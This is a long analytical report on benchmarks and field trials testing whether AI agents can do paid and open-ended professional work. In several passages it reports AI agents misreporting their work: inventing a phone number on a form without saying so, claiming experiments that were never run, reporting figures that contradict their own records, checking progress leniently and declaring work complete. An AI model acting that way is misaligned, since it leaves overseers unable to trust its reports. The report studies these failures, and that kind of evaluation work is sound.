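Sceptics often point to mistakes that no competent person would make. Anyone who can book a flight to New York for "Friday morning" can also book one for "Friday AM". If an agent can do only the first, it probably isn't working from the meaning of the request. Rabanser and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in many models, which did worse when the same instructions were reworded. The researchers call it counterintuitive that models coped with real technical failures but not with superficial changes in wording.

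The usual reply is that people make strange mistakes too. They leave the house with the oven on, and rewording a question can change their answers. METR's skilled professionals also failed some of their attempts, and METR leaves those failures out when it calculates how long a task takes. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for them would raise the AI models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

Repeated runs can help settle which errors matter. If an agent completes a task on some attempts and fails on others, it has the ability, and its failures resemble a person's lapses. An agent that fails every time at a task that ordinary people find easy probably lacks an ability, unless the task is faulty. The sceptic's best evidence would therefore be an agent that always succeeds with one wording of a request and always fails with another that means the same thing. An odd mistake that someone saw once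 and posted online is much weaker evidence.

Defenders of AI also argue that no organisation relies on its staff being infallible. Accountants audit each other's books, and editors check reporters' facts. This is a good argument that AI can be useful despite its errors, but checks work best when the checker and the worker make different mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors independently, only 1% will get past both. Pan and colleagues warn that agents running on the same model tend to fail together, so their error rates can't simply be multiplied. A second copy of the same model might miss nearly everything the first missed.

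Human reviewers don't share the model's blind spots, but they are used to human mistakes. An editor may look for a misspelt name or a wrong date in a colleague's work and never think to check whether a cited book exists. Reviewers can learn what to look for, but if an agent's errors could be anywhere, checking its work may take as long as doing the work themselves. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but shouldn't work unsupervised.

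Rabanser and colleagues compared only AI models, so their results don't show whether such an agent is less reliable than a person. Researchers could measure how consistent an airline's own staff are by having them handle the same 26 cases several times, with enough weeks in between to forget their earlier decisions.

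## Can AI produce work that a paying client would accept?

Three benchmarks give AI agents the kind of work professionals are paid to do, then grade the finished product. They judge it much as a client would judge a freelancer's floor plan, mostly by whether it is good enough to use.

OpenAI released GDPval, whose name alludes to gross domestic product, in autumn 2025. The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index (RLI) the same autumn. Agents' Last Exam, led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, followed in June 2026.

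| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | 1,320 tasks that experts in 44 occupations based on their own work | 240 past projects, mostly from freelancers | 1,490 tasks, mostly from projects that experts had already finished |
| Human time | 7 hours on average | 29 hours on average | Hours to weeks |
| What the AI receives | Full instructions and any reference files | The client's brief and files | Instructions, files and a computer with the relevant software |
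| Who grades | Professionals in the same occupation | Three trained evaluators | Mostly computer scripts |
| What counts as success | Work as good as the expert's, or better | Work as good as the professional's, which a reasonable client would accept | Full marks |
| Best result at first | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) | 24.0% (GPT-5.5) |
| Best recent result | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, by February 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026, on a revised set of tasks) |

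### Who sets the work and who grades it

The experts who wrote the tasks in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had an average of 14 years' experience. One task is to prepare a price quotation from a medical equipment manufacturer, and another is to write a report on an insurance claim. A grader from the same occupation compares unlabeled work by the AI and a human expert, then picks the better one or calls it a tie. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Graders could probably still identify the AI at times, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

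Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought most of the projects in the *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) from freelancers, who had originally charged a median of $200 and an average of $633. The evaluators reached the same verdict 94.4% of the time, but they spent an average of only 11 minutes judging each piece of AI work. That is long enough to notice that a video lasts eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes, but it may be too short to find subtler faults. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluators to agree less as AI's work becomes more complex.

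*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses scripts to grade work wherever it can, which makes grading cheap and repeatable but limits the kinds of work it can include. It wouldn't accept a task such as designing a role-playing game with monsters, because there is no right answer to check, but it would accept reproducing an existing game, because a script can compare the copy with the original.

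### How much have the scores risen?

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports July RLI scores of 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some of the rise from 2.5% comes from better elicitation. According to Brand and Burnham's review for Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), agents in the first evaluations had an hour per project and little relevant software. By July, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised their work as a demanding client would. But Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 in a similar set-up, although with a larger budget because it costs more to run, so better models must account for much of the improvement.

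OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, but did not say what the figure measured. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, an archived leaderboard from a company that helps fund the benchmark, lists 59.3% as Astra's average score with partial credit. Astra fully completed only 34.2% of the tasks.

The best pass rate rose from 24.0% for GPT-5.5 in June to 34.2% for Astra three months later. The average score rose by about 17 points, from about 42% to 59.3%. We calculated the June average by weighting GPT-5.5's results on the three levels of difficulty by the number of tasks. This is fast progress, but comparing 59.3% with 24.0% would wrongly suggest that the best result more than doubled, because the first is an average score and the second is a pass rate.

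Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers a revised set of 122 public tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 56 of them (45.9%) and Astra passed 52 (42.6%). The same Astra model scored over eight percentage points lower on the previous version, so the new set is evidently easier or has fewer faulty tasks. Gemini's score therefore isn't comparable with the results from June.

By February, GPT-5.2 Pro had overtaken the experts on GDPval. Its work won 60% of comparisons, tied 14% and lost 26%. If two equally good professionals tied 14% of the time, each would win 43%, so each would win or tie 57% of comparisons, well below the model's 74%.

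OpenAI's launch table for Astra doesn't include GDPval, but the testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version, which compares models using Elo ratings. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A gap of that size means judges would prefer Astra's work to Sol's about 44% of the time. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have scored lower because it did less work.

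Claude Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* with 1,866 points. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* fixes the score of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600 points. The ranking therefore shows which models do better work than others, but not whether any does better work than a professional.

### One ring under two grading rules

One RLI client had an engagement ring with a rectangular, emerald-cut stone. The client asked for a 3D model of the ring with a marquise-cut stone, which is pointed at both ends, and realistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold.

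Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' rings, but its prongs, the small metal claws that hold the stone, were crude and rounded. Under the RLI's rule, the ring passes only if a reasonable client would accept it as finished work. The Center for AI Safety says a client wouldn't, so the ring fails, just as an empty file would.

Agents' Last Exam doesn't include this project, but we can apply its most common grading method. A script would first check that the 3D file opened properly and give the agent zero if it didn't. The script might then compare the stone, the band and other parts with a jeweller's reference model. If there were ten equally weighted checks and only the prongs failed, the ring would score 90% but still wouldn't pass. If the test's designers hadn't included a check for the prongs, the same ring would get full marks.

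Mazeika and colleagues considered using checklists for the RLI, but found in early trials that an agent could satisfy every item and still hand over work that no professional would, especially in design. Their own rule is less clear about work that is slightly worse than the freelancer's but good enough to use, which many clients would accept at a quarter of the price.

Human evaluators are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until its verdicts on older models matched the human pass rate of 3.3%, then used it on newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, alongside a malformed 3D model. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D model to find the flaws, and AI agents are still poor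 at using the software this requires. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so automated grading can help track progress.

### How can one model score 71% and 2.5%?

GPT-5.2 matched or beat the experts on 71% of GDPval's tasks, but its best result on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* was 2.5%. The two tests used different effort settings, though this can explain at most a small part of the gap.

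The instructions probably don't explain why models do worse on the RLI than on GDPval. GDPval spells out each task while the RLI uses a client's brief, but Mazeika and colleagues made sure that each brief and its files contained everything the agent needed. Nor are all of GDPval's tasks well specified. *DAYJOB* (2026), a newer benchmark of professional work, notes that GDPval's expert graders rated 89% of the public tasks that way. Both tests are easier in this respect than most jobs, where workers often have to find out what the boss wants. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval when they received less context.

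The length of the projects doesn't explain the gap either. RLI projects take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks on average, but within the RLI, models were no less successful on long projects than on short ones. The Center for AI Safety concluded that it couldn't sensibly calculate time horizons from the RLI. A model might finish hours' worth of programming in minutes but fail at a music transcription that a professional could do quickly.

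The kind of work seems to matter most. GDPval mainly covers documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while the RLI focuses more on design, animation and video, partly because its evaluators need to be able to see or hear the result. An agent can reread a report it has written, but to check an animated advertisement it has to watch the video and notice whether the pictures match the voice-over. Mazeika and colleagues traced many of the early failures to agents' inability to check and correct such work. The few early successes included written reports and interactive charts, which rely mostly on text and code, but also some sound effects and logos.

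The pass rules probably widen the gap, though nobody has measured by how much. On GDPval, an AI can win because the expert's work was poor, even if a client would have rejected both. On the RLI, the AI's work must also be good enough to sell.

One test can miss abilities that another reveals. In the first results from Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of tasks and Fable 5 passed 22.0%, a difference of three tasks. On the RLI, Fable 5 completed two and a half times as many projects as GPT-5.5. Agents' Last Exam also includes design software, but agents often avoided it and wrote scripts instead. Sun and colleagues attributed about three-quarters of the Claude Opus 4.7 failures they studied to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, which they took as a sign that the model lacked specialist knowledge.

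None of this shows how a second professional would do. A competent jeweller might make a good ring that evaluators liked slightly less than the original. In METR's programming study, maintainers turned down some human fixes that their projects had once accepted. A second professional would probably score well below 100% on the RLI or Agents' Last Exam, and the organisers could measure this by paying other freelancers to repeat some of the projects.

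### Has business use kept up with the scores?

AI does not yet appear to have transformed office work, even if it can match professionals on three-quarters of GDPval's tasks. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, only 37% of companies reported any effect on their operating profit. Even at Google DeepMind, where AI writes most of the production code, about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, Decrypt reported in October.

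Individuals have been quicker to adopt AI. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count of more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. This is weak evidence that AI took over the work, since a company may prefer to blame AI for cuts caused by falling sales.

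Brand and Burnham had predicted something like this. They wrote in February that even near-perfect scores on GDPval and the RLI wouldn't mean that AI could do whole jobs, because the tasks are self-contained and clearly defined. They expected people to spend less time producing work and more time planning it, delegating it and checking the results. DeepMind's programmers seem to work much like this.

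### Missing ability or slow adoption?

Patel, who doubts that AI can learn on the job, argued in December 2025 that blaming slow adoption is mostly a way to excuse AI's missing capabilities. An AI that worked like a good employee would be easier to take on than a person, because it could read all of a company's documents in minutes. On this view, companies would already have hired millions of such workers if they existed. Sun and colleagues think AI's muted economic effects point to a problem with the evidence for its abilities, because the most popular benchmarks don't test sustained work on real jobs.

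Low success rates could hold back adoption even when AI is cheap. Suppose a client tries an AI on every project and pays a freelancer $633 whenever it fails. At Fable 5's success rate of 15.8%, the client saves an average of $100 per project in freelancers' fees. The client comes out ahead only if the AI's attempt and the time spent checking it cost less than that, and in the benchmark Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project on the attempt alone. At a 60% success rate, the average saving would be about $380. The real figures depend on which projects the AI can do, but adoption could stay low for years and then rise quickly once success rates passed a certain point.

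Patwardhan and colleagues, however, call adoption a lagging indicator. They point out that electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because laws, habits and procedures had to change first. They built GDPval partly to measure AI's ability before its effects appear.

Judging robots by how often companies use them would badly underestimate what they can do. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, though mostly in limited settings. They are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3% of job tasks.

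Price is a smaller obstacle for software. A typical run on Agents' Last Exam cost between $3 and $10 when the benchmark came out. But a law firm may still have to work out who is responsible for an AI's mistakes and whether the AI can be given access to confidential files. Surveys also lag behind the models. McKinsey's came out before Astra, and few companies can have reorganised their work around a model released in September.

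Slow adoption could also reflect gradual improvement in AI. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged how AI handled text-based job tasks. It found that AI was improving gradually across many kinds of work, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. If so, even a company with no legal or technical obstacles might expand its use of AI a little at a time.

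The two explanations are easiest to tell apart where the usual obstacles are small, as at Google DeepMind, whose staff understand the models and can use them before anyone else. So many code changes there still needed a person that this is some evidence the models lack the ability to work alone. It isn't conclusive, because "steering" might mean hours of correction or a single sentence about what to build. The company would need to report how often a change would have failed without the person's help.

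Freelance platforms are another good place to test this, because a client can buy one project without reorganising anything. Researchers could offer clients finished work for a fixed price, tell them that either a person or an AI might do it, and charge only if they accept the result. They would then compare AI's work with people's by how often clients accepted it, asked for changes, or came back with another project. If clients accepted AI's work as often as people's, slow adoption elsewhere would be weak evidence about its abilities.

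Researchers could also follow companies that have already given agents the access and legal approval they need. If those companies gave agents much more work whenever a better model arrived, while other companies did not, both explanations would be partly right, because ability would be limiting the prepared companies and slow adoption would be limiting the rest. If even the prepared companies gave agents little more work while benchmark scores rose sharply, sceptics would have good reason to doubt that the benchmarks measured the work companies need.

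In design and video, the best RLI result is still low, which may be enough to explain slow adoption. Office work is harder to explain, because GDPval's high scores suggest that AI should already have had a larger effect there. Either companies are slow to use what AI can already do, or the tests leave out too much of the job.

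## Could AI take on open-ended work like a new employee?

Unlike a freelancer, who completes a brief and sends an invoice, a new employee starts with a password, a few introductions and a list of duties that may soon be out of date. Suppose a touring theatre company hires a bookings assistant. In her first month she learns that one venue ignores email and answers only the phone, which nobody had written down. She notices that two documents disagree about the discount for schools and asks which is right. The van breaks down on the day she planned to finish the budget, so she finds another van first. By the third month her manager trusts her to sign small contracts without asking.

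Benchmarks made of separate paid tasks leave out nearly all of this. *WorkWorlds* (2026) compares such tasks to a case in a job interview, because an expert has designed the materials around the question. When agents got everything an employee in that job could see, the share of grading criteria they met fell from 76.7% to 68.0%. This drop is fairly small, so sorting useful files from useless ones may not be the hardest part of a job for AI. The assistant's other problems involved colleagues, timing and trust.

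### Two tests based on jobs

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. He suggested measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, calls this test even more demanding than one in which a robot enrols at a university and earns a degree.

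A single system that could do most jobs would be hard for a sceptic to dismiss. But the fraction of jobs that machines can do may also rise for reasons unrelated to general intelligence, as when push-buttons replaced human lift operators. A thousand specialised programs could also pass the test together, which Nilsson wanted to avoid. He argued for general-purpose systems that could be taught any job, as people can. A tester could check for this by giving one system a series of jobs, each with about as much training as a new employee would get. The test also includes physical jobs, so a system that could do all desk work might still fail.

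Andrew Ng's *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (January 2026) proposes a smaller version called the Turing-AGI Test. A judge designs several days of work and doesn't reveal it beforehand. The candidate, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as Zoom. In Ng's example, the candidate trains as a call-centre operator and then takes calls, with feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

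The secrecy is the best feature of this design because developers can't tune a model to a job that a judge hasn't yet thought of. They can still guess, though, and customer service, Ng's example, is an obvious job to prepare for. An AI that passed that test might be bad at planning a tour. A pass would be good evidence of general ability only if several judges chose very different jobs, and Ng doesn't say how many judges there should be.

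The result also depends on the judge, since a lenient one could pick work that AI already does well and a hostile one could pick tasks on a website full of CAPTCHAs. Ng writes that it would be "a good thing" if every AI system fell short, because that would deflate the hype about AGI. AI companies would want their systems to pass, so neither he nor they should appoint the judges. The test also lasts only a few days, which is enough time to learn a call centre's script but probably not to earn anyone's trust.

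### Simulated companies

Testing an AI over months of employment is slow and expensive, so several research teams have built simulated companies. In *OfficeTown* (2026), earlier decisions, messages and permissions affect later assignments. *AutoBuddy* (2026) puts an agent in charge of one employee's email, chat, calendar and files, and tests whether the agent finds work that needs doing without being told about it.

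The most recent results come from ORGWorld, which tested 18 models on simulated nine-hour workdays with changing responsibilities and company rules. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the models completed fewer than 20%. Even the best model failed to complete about three days in ten, which would worry a manager unless experienced staff also found those days hard.

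Simulated colleagues are the weak point of these tests. *CoworkerBench* (2026) compares how benchmarks keep them reliable, for example by controlling when a simulated person acts and what that person can see. ORGWorld uses scripts written in advance. Scripts make a test repeatable, but a real colleague may forget to reply or lose patience with a newcomer who keeps asking the same question. The simulations can also be used to train models. OfficeTown reports that training on its data improved models' scores on other benchmarks.

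### An agent publishes an iPhone app

Another approach is to give an agent one long task in the real world and watch closely. Kapoor and colleagues define these open-world evaluations by five loose criteria:

- The task takes place in the real world and not in a sealed copy of it.
- It would take a person days or weeks.
- There is only one task, or a handful.
- People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle.
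- Researchers judge the result mainly by studying what the agent did, not by an average score.

An evaluation doesn't have to meet all five. Anthropic's office shop, where customers talked the agent into giving away stock, is a well-known example.

Kapoor and 16 other researchers started a project called CRUX to run such trials regularly. The first trial, in spring 2026, required Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The researchers were more interested in the paperwork than the programming. The paperwork included security certificates, a published privacy policy and Apple's review.

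The agent built and submitted an app for breathing exercises in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The trial cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went to building and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest went to checking for updates, because the researchers had set the agent to check every five minutes. Partway through, without being asked, the agent changed how it checked and cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3.

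Kapoor and colleagues count two errors. The agent couldn't find login details it already had, and needed a person's help. It also invented a phone number for Apple's form, which Apple accepted. The second error would probably worry an employer more, because an assistant who mislays a password can ask for it again, but someone has to check every form if the assistant enters false details without saying so. The researchers noticed the number only when they later reviewed the logs. They had told the agent that they would judge it partly on how rarely it needed unnecessary help, which may have discouraged it from asking.

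People stepped in four more times because of Apple's rules or faults in the set-up, which don't count as errors by the agent. They had also spent about eight hours preparing its computer and accounts. The finished app's sound switch doesn't work. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the trial didn't show how the agent would respond to criticism.

One success shows that an agent can do a task, but not how often it would succeed again. The trial can't be repeated exactly, because Apple's reviewers and rules change and an account of how the agent succeeded is now online. Princeton says CRUX has completed several experiments and plans a new one every one or two months.

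### Six days to answer a research question

In a later CRUX trial, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, August 2026), researchers gave an agent much more open-ended work. They found two papers on AI that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public. They gave the agent the central question of each paper and asked it to write its own paper, which the original authors then graded. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

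One paper was about how language models' personas are structured and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 of model use and separate funds for computing.

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented computers that kept crashing, and caught a statistical error that had briefly seemed to overturn a result. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed 12 of their collaborators beforehand, and nine of the 11 who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve.

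On a six-point scale, the authors gave one of the agents' papers a 2 ("reject") and the other a 1 ("strong reject"). Both thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were poor, and moved on to something safer. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, wrote that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". In the other project, the agent tested a few possible warning signals, found that none worked, and argued that no such signal could exist.

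Anyone who has supervised a new employee would recognize several of the failures. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer rejected the paper again. That reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents responded to rejections by adding caveats when they should have started again. They also exceeded the conference's page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected both papers unread.

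Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, in case the original harness had caused the earlier failures. Unlike the first agents, this one spent its budget too quickly, using the full $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It used a real-world dataset, which the first agents had mostly failed to do, but it also made no original contribution.

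### How much do two rejections show?

Two projects are a tiny sample. An agent that could write an acceptable paper half the time would have a 25% chance of failing at both. The detailed logs make the result more convincing, because similar mistakes appeared in every run. But they don't show how often the agents would fail on other questions, especially less creative ones.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own way to answer the questions. The researchers could have reduced this bias by mixing in papers by newcomers to the question who had the same six days. Such papers would also have supplied a human baseline. The original authors worked for months and used far more computing, and many capable graduates would probably write a poor paper in six days. A comparison with newcomers might show that the agents' papers were typical of beginners'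 work, or that beginners were much better at recognising a dead end.

Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they have released reviews, logs and other material so that others can check their interpretation. As supporting evidence, they cited the board game at which three leading models had failed to improve with practice. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans on EBR-bench* has since reported that newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models, improved substantially over ten attempts.

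### None of 135 papers passed

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on more questions in October. Ten scientists, most connected with US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to published or forthcoming papers. One was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum computing method could tolerate before it gave wrong answers. Nine agents attempted all 15 with no time limit, and the testers restarted an agent up to five times if it hadn't finished.

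A submission had to be honest, be complete, and meet the scientist's standard for a successful study. None of the 135 submissions met all these conditions, and 114 failed the honesty check. In 68 cases the agent reported work it had never done, and in 85 it reported numbers that contradicted its own records.

Claude Opus 4.8 made false claims of completed work in nine of its 15 submissions here, while GPT-6 Astra did so in only one. Opus had shown no sign of misrepresenting results in its shadow-evaluation papers. That may be because the instructions for those evaluations told a supervising agent to double-check its assistants, and it caught five false or invented results.

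Some of the false claims look more like carelessness than fraud. Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but omitted four from its schedule. It then wrote a program that checked its progress against the same schedule and reported that all 41 runs were complete. Lee and colleagues examined the logs of 64 submissions and found this kind of lenient self-checking in 58.

The score of zero makes the best agents look worse than they are. Astra satisfied 83.6% of the items about the research itself, but missing one item was enough to fail. If the pass mark had been 90% of the items, four of its 15 submissions would have met the scientists' standard. Many failures were partly clerical, such as not including a plan dated before the experiments. Claude Opus 5 drafted the items and the scientists edited them, so the list may also be stricter than what a scientist would demand of a colleague. Grading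 human follow-ups to the same papers by the same rules would show whether requiring 100% is reasonable.

Astra judged the papers, including its own, which is a good reason to distrust its lead over the other models. But a bias toward its own work would hardly explain why it gave its own papers failing grades.

The recent proofs in mathematics show that AI can do original research, and neither study contradicts that. But a computer can check a proof, whereas the agents in these studies had to decide which experiment would settle a question and whether their evidence was good enough. *OpenAI's research starts compounding on itself* (Linford, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it has met its goal of an "automated research intern". That claim is compatible with the agents' failures, because an intern usually has a supervisor who chooses the question and notices when the work has gone wrong.

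### A researcher tries to hand over his own job

Few jobs involve writing conference papers. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), the researcher Anson Ho tried to delegate to AI three tasks that he or his colleagues had done.

| Task | What happened | Ho's forecast for success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website for an economic model with over 40 parameters | Claude Code made a working site with wrong predictions and missing features | 10% by the end of 2026, 50% by late 2027 |
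| Write a newsletter article from data he supplied | After two rounds of feedback and about 40 comments, Ho would still rather have started again | 5% by the end of 2026, 50% by late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article to two websites | ChatGPT Atlas moved the main text to one site but invented the footnotes | 10% by the end of 2026, 50% by mid-2028 |

The third task is the most revealing. It is dull work that takes Ho about two hours, and anyone comfortable with a computer could learn it. At one point the agent's cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers. Even if an agent usually got the footnotes right, an employer would still need to know that it wouldn't press that button.

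Ho spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each task and judged the results himself, so his trial tested ordinary use rather than the models' best performance. Epoch AI later expanded the trial. Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an October test of six models on 11 tasks from the organisation's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements a human employee would have to meet.

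The models tended to meet the easier requirements, so the 65% figure doesn't mean they were 65% of the way to doing the work. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. However, Fable 5.1 became good enough at making basic charts that the researchers dropped that task from the test and partly automated it at Epoch AI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and none met the standard for employees.

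Even full marks on all these tasks wouldn't mean that AI could do Ho's job. He gives the example of preparing podcast questions. If AI became better at this than his colleagues, they would spend their time asking good follow-up questions during the recording, which may be harder to automate. Part of an employee's job is to notice what has become the most useful thing to do.

People who think AGI is close can accept all of this. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defining AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He explicitly excludes dealing with other people and most actual jobs, since computer tasks are only one part of them, so Fable 5.2 could meet his definition and still be a poor colleague.

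### A probation test

The illustrative design below combines parts of these tests into a probation period like the one many employers give new staff. Nobody has run it, and the numbers are only examples.

| Part | What the testers would do |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Draw five remote office jobs by lot, after the developer has handed over the agent |
| Length | 12 weeks |
| Onboarding | Give every newcomer the same handbook, accounts and week of training, and leave some rules for them to discover from colleagues |
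| Comparison group | Place 250 newly hired people and 250 copies of the agent, 50 of each in each job |
| Changing priorities | Move a deadline, withdraw an instruction, transfer a helpful colleague and have two managers make conflicting requests, without warning |
| Permitted help | Let colleagues answer questions and record the time it takes, let a technician deal with CAPTCHAs and identity checks, and bar the developer from any contact with the agent |
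| Assessment | Ask managers who don't know which newcomers are AI whether they would keep each one |
| Audit | Check a sample of finished work against the records |

In the theatre company, the agent and the human assistants would work by email and chat. In week four the manager would end the discount for schools, and in week six a school would ask for it. In week eight the colleague who knows that one venue doesn't answer email would move to another department. In week ten one manager would want the budget done first and another would want the contracts done first, and a good assistant would tell both of them about the conflict.

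Keeping the managers blind would be difficult. An agent can answer a long email in seconds, so the testers would have to slow its replies to a human pace. At the end, they would also ask the managers to guess which assistants were AI. If most guessed correctly, the managers' verdicts might reflect their opinions of AI. Managers and colleagues would have to agree beforehand to work with assistants that might be AI, and customers would need to be told too.

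The testers would publish the pass rule before they started. One reasonable rule is that the agent passes if the testers can be 95% confident that the share of agents managers keep is no more than ten percentage points below the share of people they keep. Suppose managers keep 80% of both groups. With 250 in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about seven points, so the agent passes. With 25 in each, it would be about 22 points, and the testers couldn't distinguish a good assistant from a fairly bad one. Two more conditions would cover faults that managers might overlook or forgive. The agent must not take up much more of its colleagues' time than the people did, and auditors must not find more false claims of finished work from the agent than from the people.

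These precautions would prevent some obvious ways to cheat. A developer couldn't train the agent for a job that the testers hadn't yet drawn, or choose a friendly employer. The testers would run the agent on their own computers so that nobody could secretly employ people to do its work. But 250 copies of one agent may all share the same weakness, so the margin of error could be too small. Five jobs are also a small sample of office work.

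At $30 an hour for 40 hours a week, the human group's wages would come to $3.6 million. Much of this might not be an extra cost, since employers could take part when they were already hiring. They would still bear the cost of any damage the agents did, and might reasonably want to limit what a newcomer could spend or send without approval. Managers could raise that limit for assistants they trusted, and the testers would record how high each assistant's limit rose.

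Time would be a bigger obstacle than money. A 12-week trial of GPT-6 Astra that began on its launch day would have ended on 26 November, after OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers could always respond to a failure by saying that the model tested was an old one. Repeating the trial on the new model would be hard, because testers would need new jobs, new surprises and several hundred more willing employers.

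A pass would be strong evidence that AI could learn ordinary office jobs about as well as a new employee, but not that it could run the company after five years. A failure would be most useful if the managers wrote down their reasons, because an agent dismissed for asking too many questions needs a different fix from one dismissed for inventing a phone number.

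## Can separate tests be added up into one measure?

Several groups of researchers have tried to combine AI test scores into a single measure, much as a manager deciding whether to keep a new assistant combines impressions of memory, judgement, speed and other qualities. The result depends heavily on how the researchers combine the scores.

### Ten abilities worth ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to combine separate tests into one measure. It defines an AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its mental abilities. The 33 authors include Marcus and the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who helped shape the theory behind the test.

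That theory, called Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) after three psychologists, comes from over a century of giving people many tests and analysing which scores rise and fall together. If people who remember word lists well also tend to remember stories well, for example, the two tests probably draw on a shared ability. CHC has dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, broad ones such as reasoning in the middle, and general intelligence at the top. One standard list has 16 broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and gave the remaining ten equal weight.

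| Area (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden card-sorting rule, and notice when it changes | 0 | 7 |
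| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just watched | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retell a short story after 48 hours' worth of other experiences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in a minute; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after someone has rotated it | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
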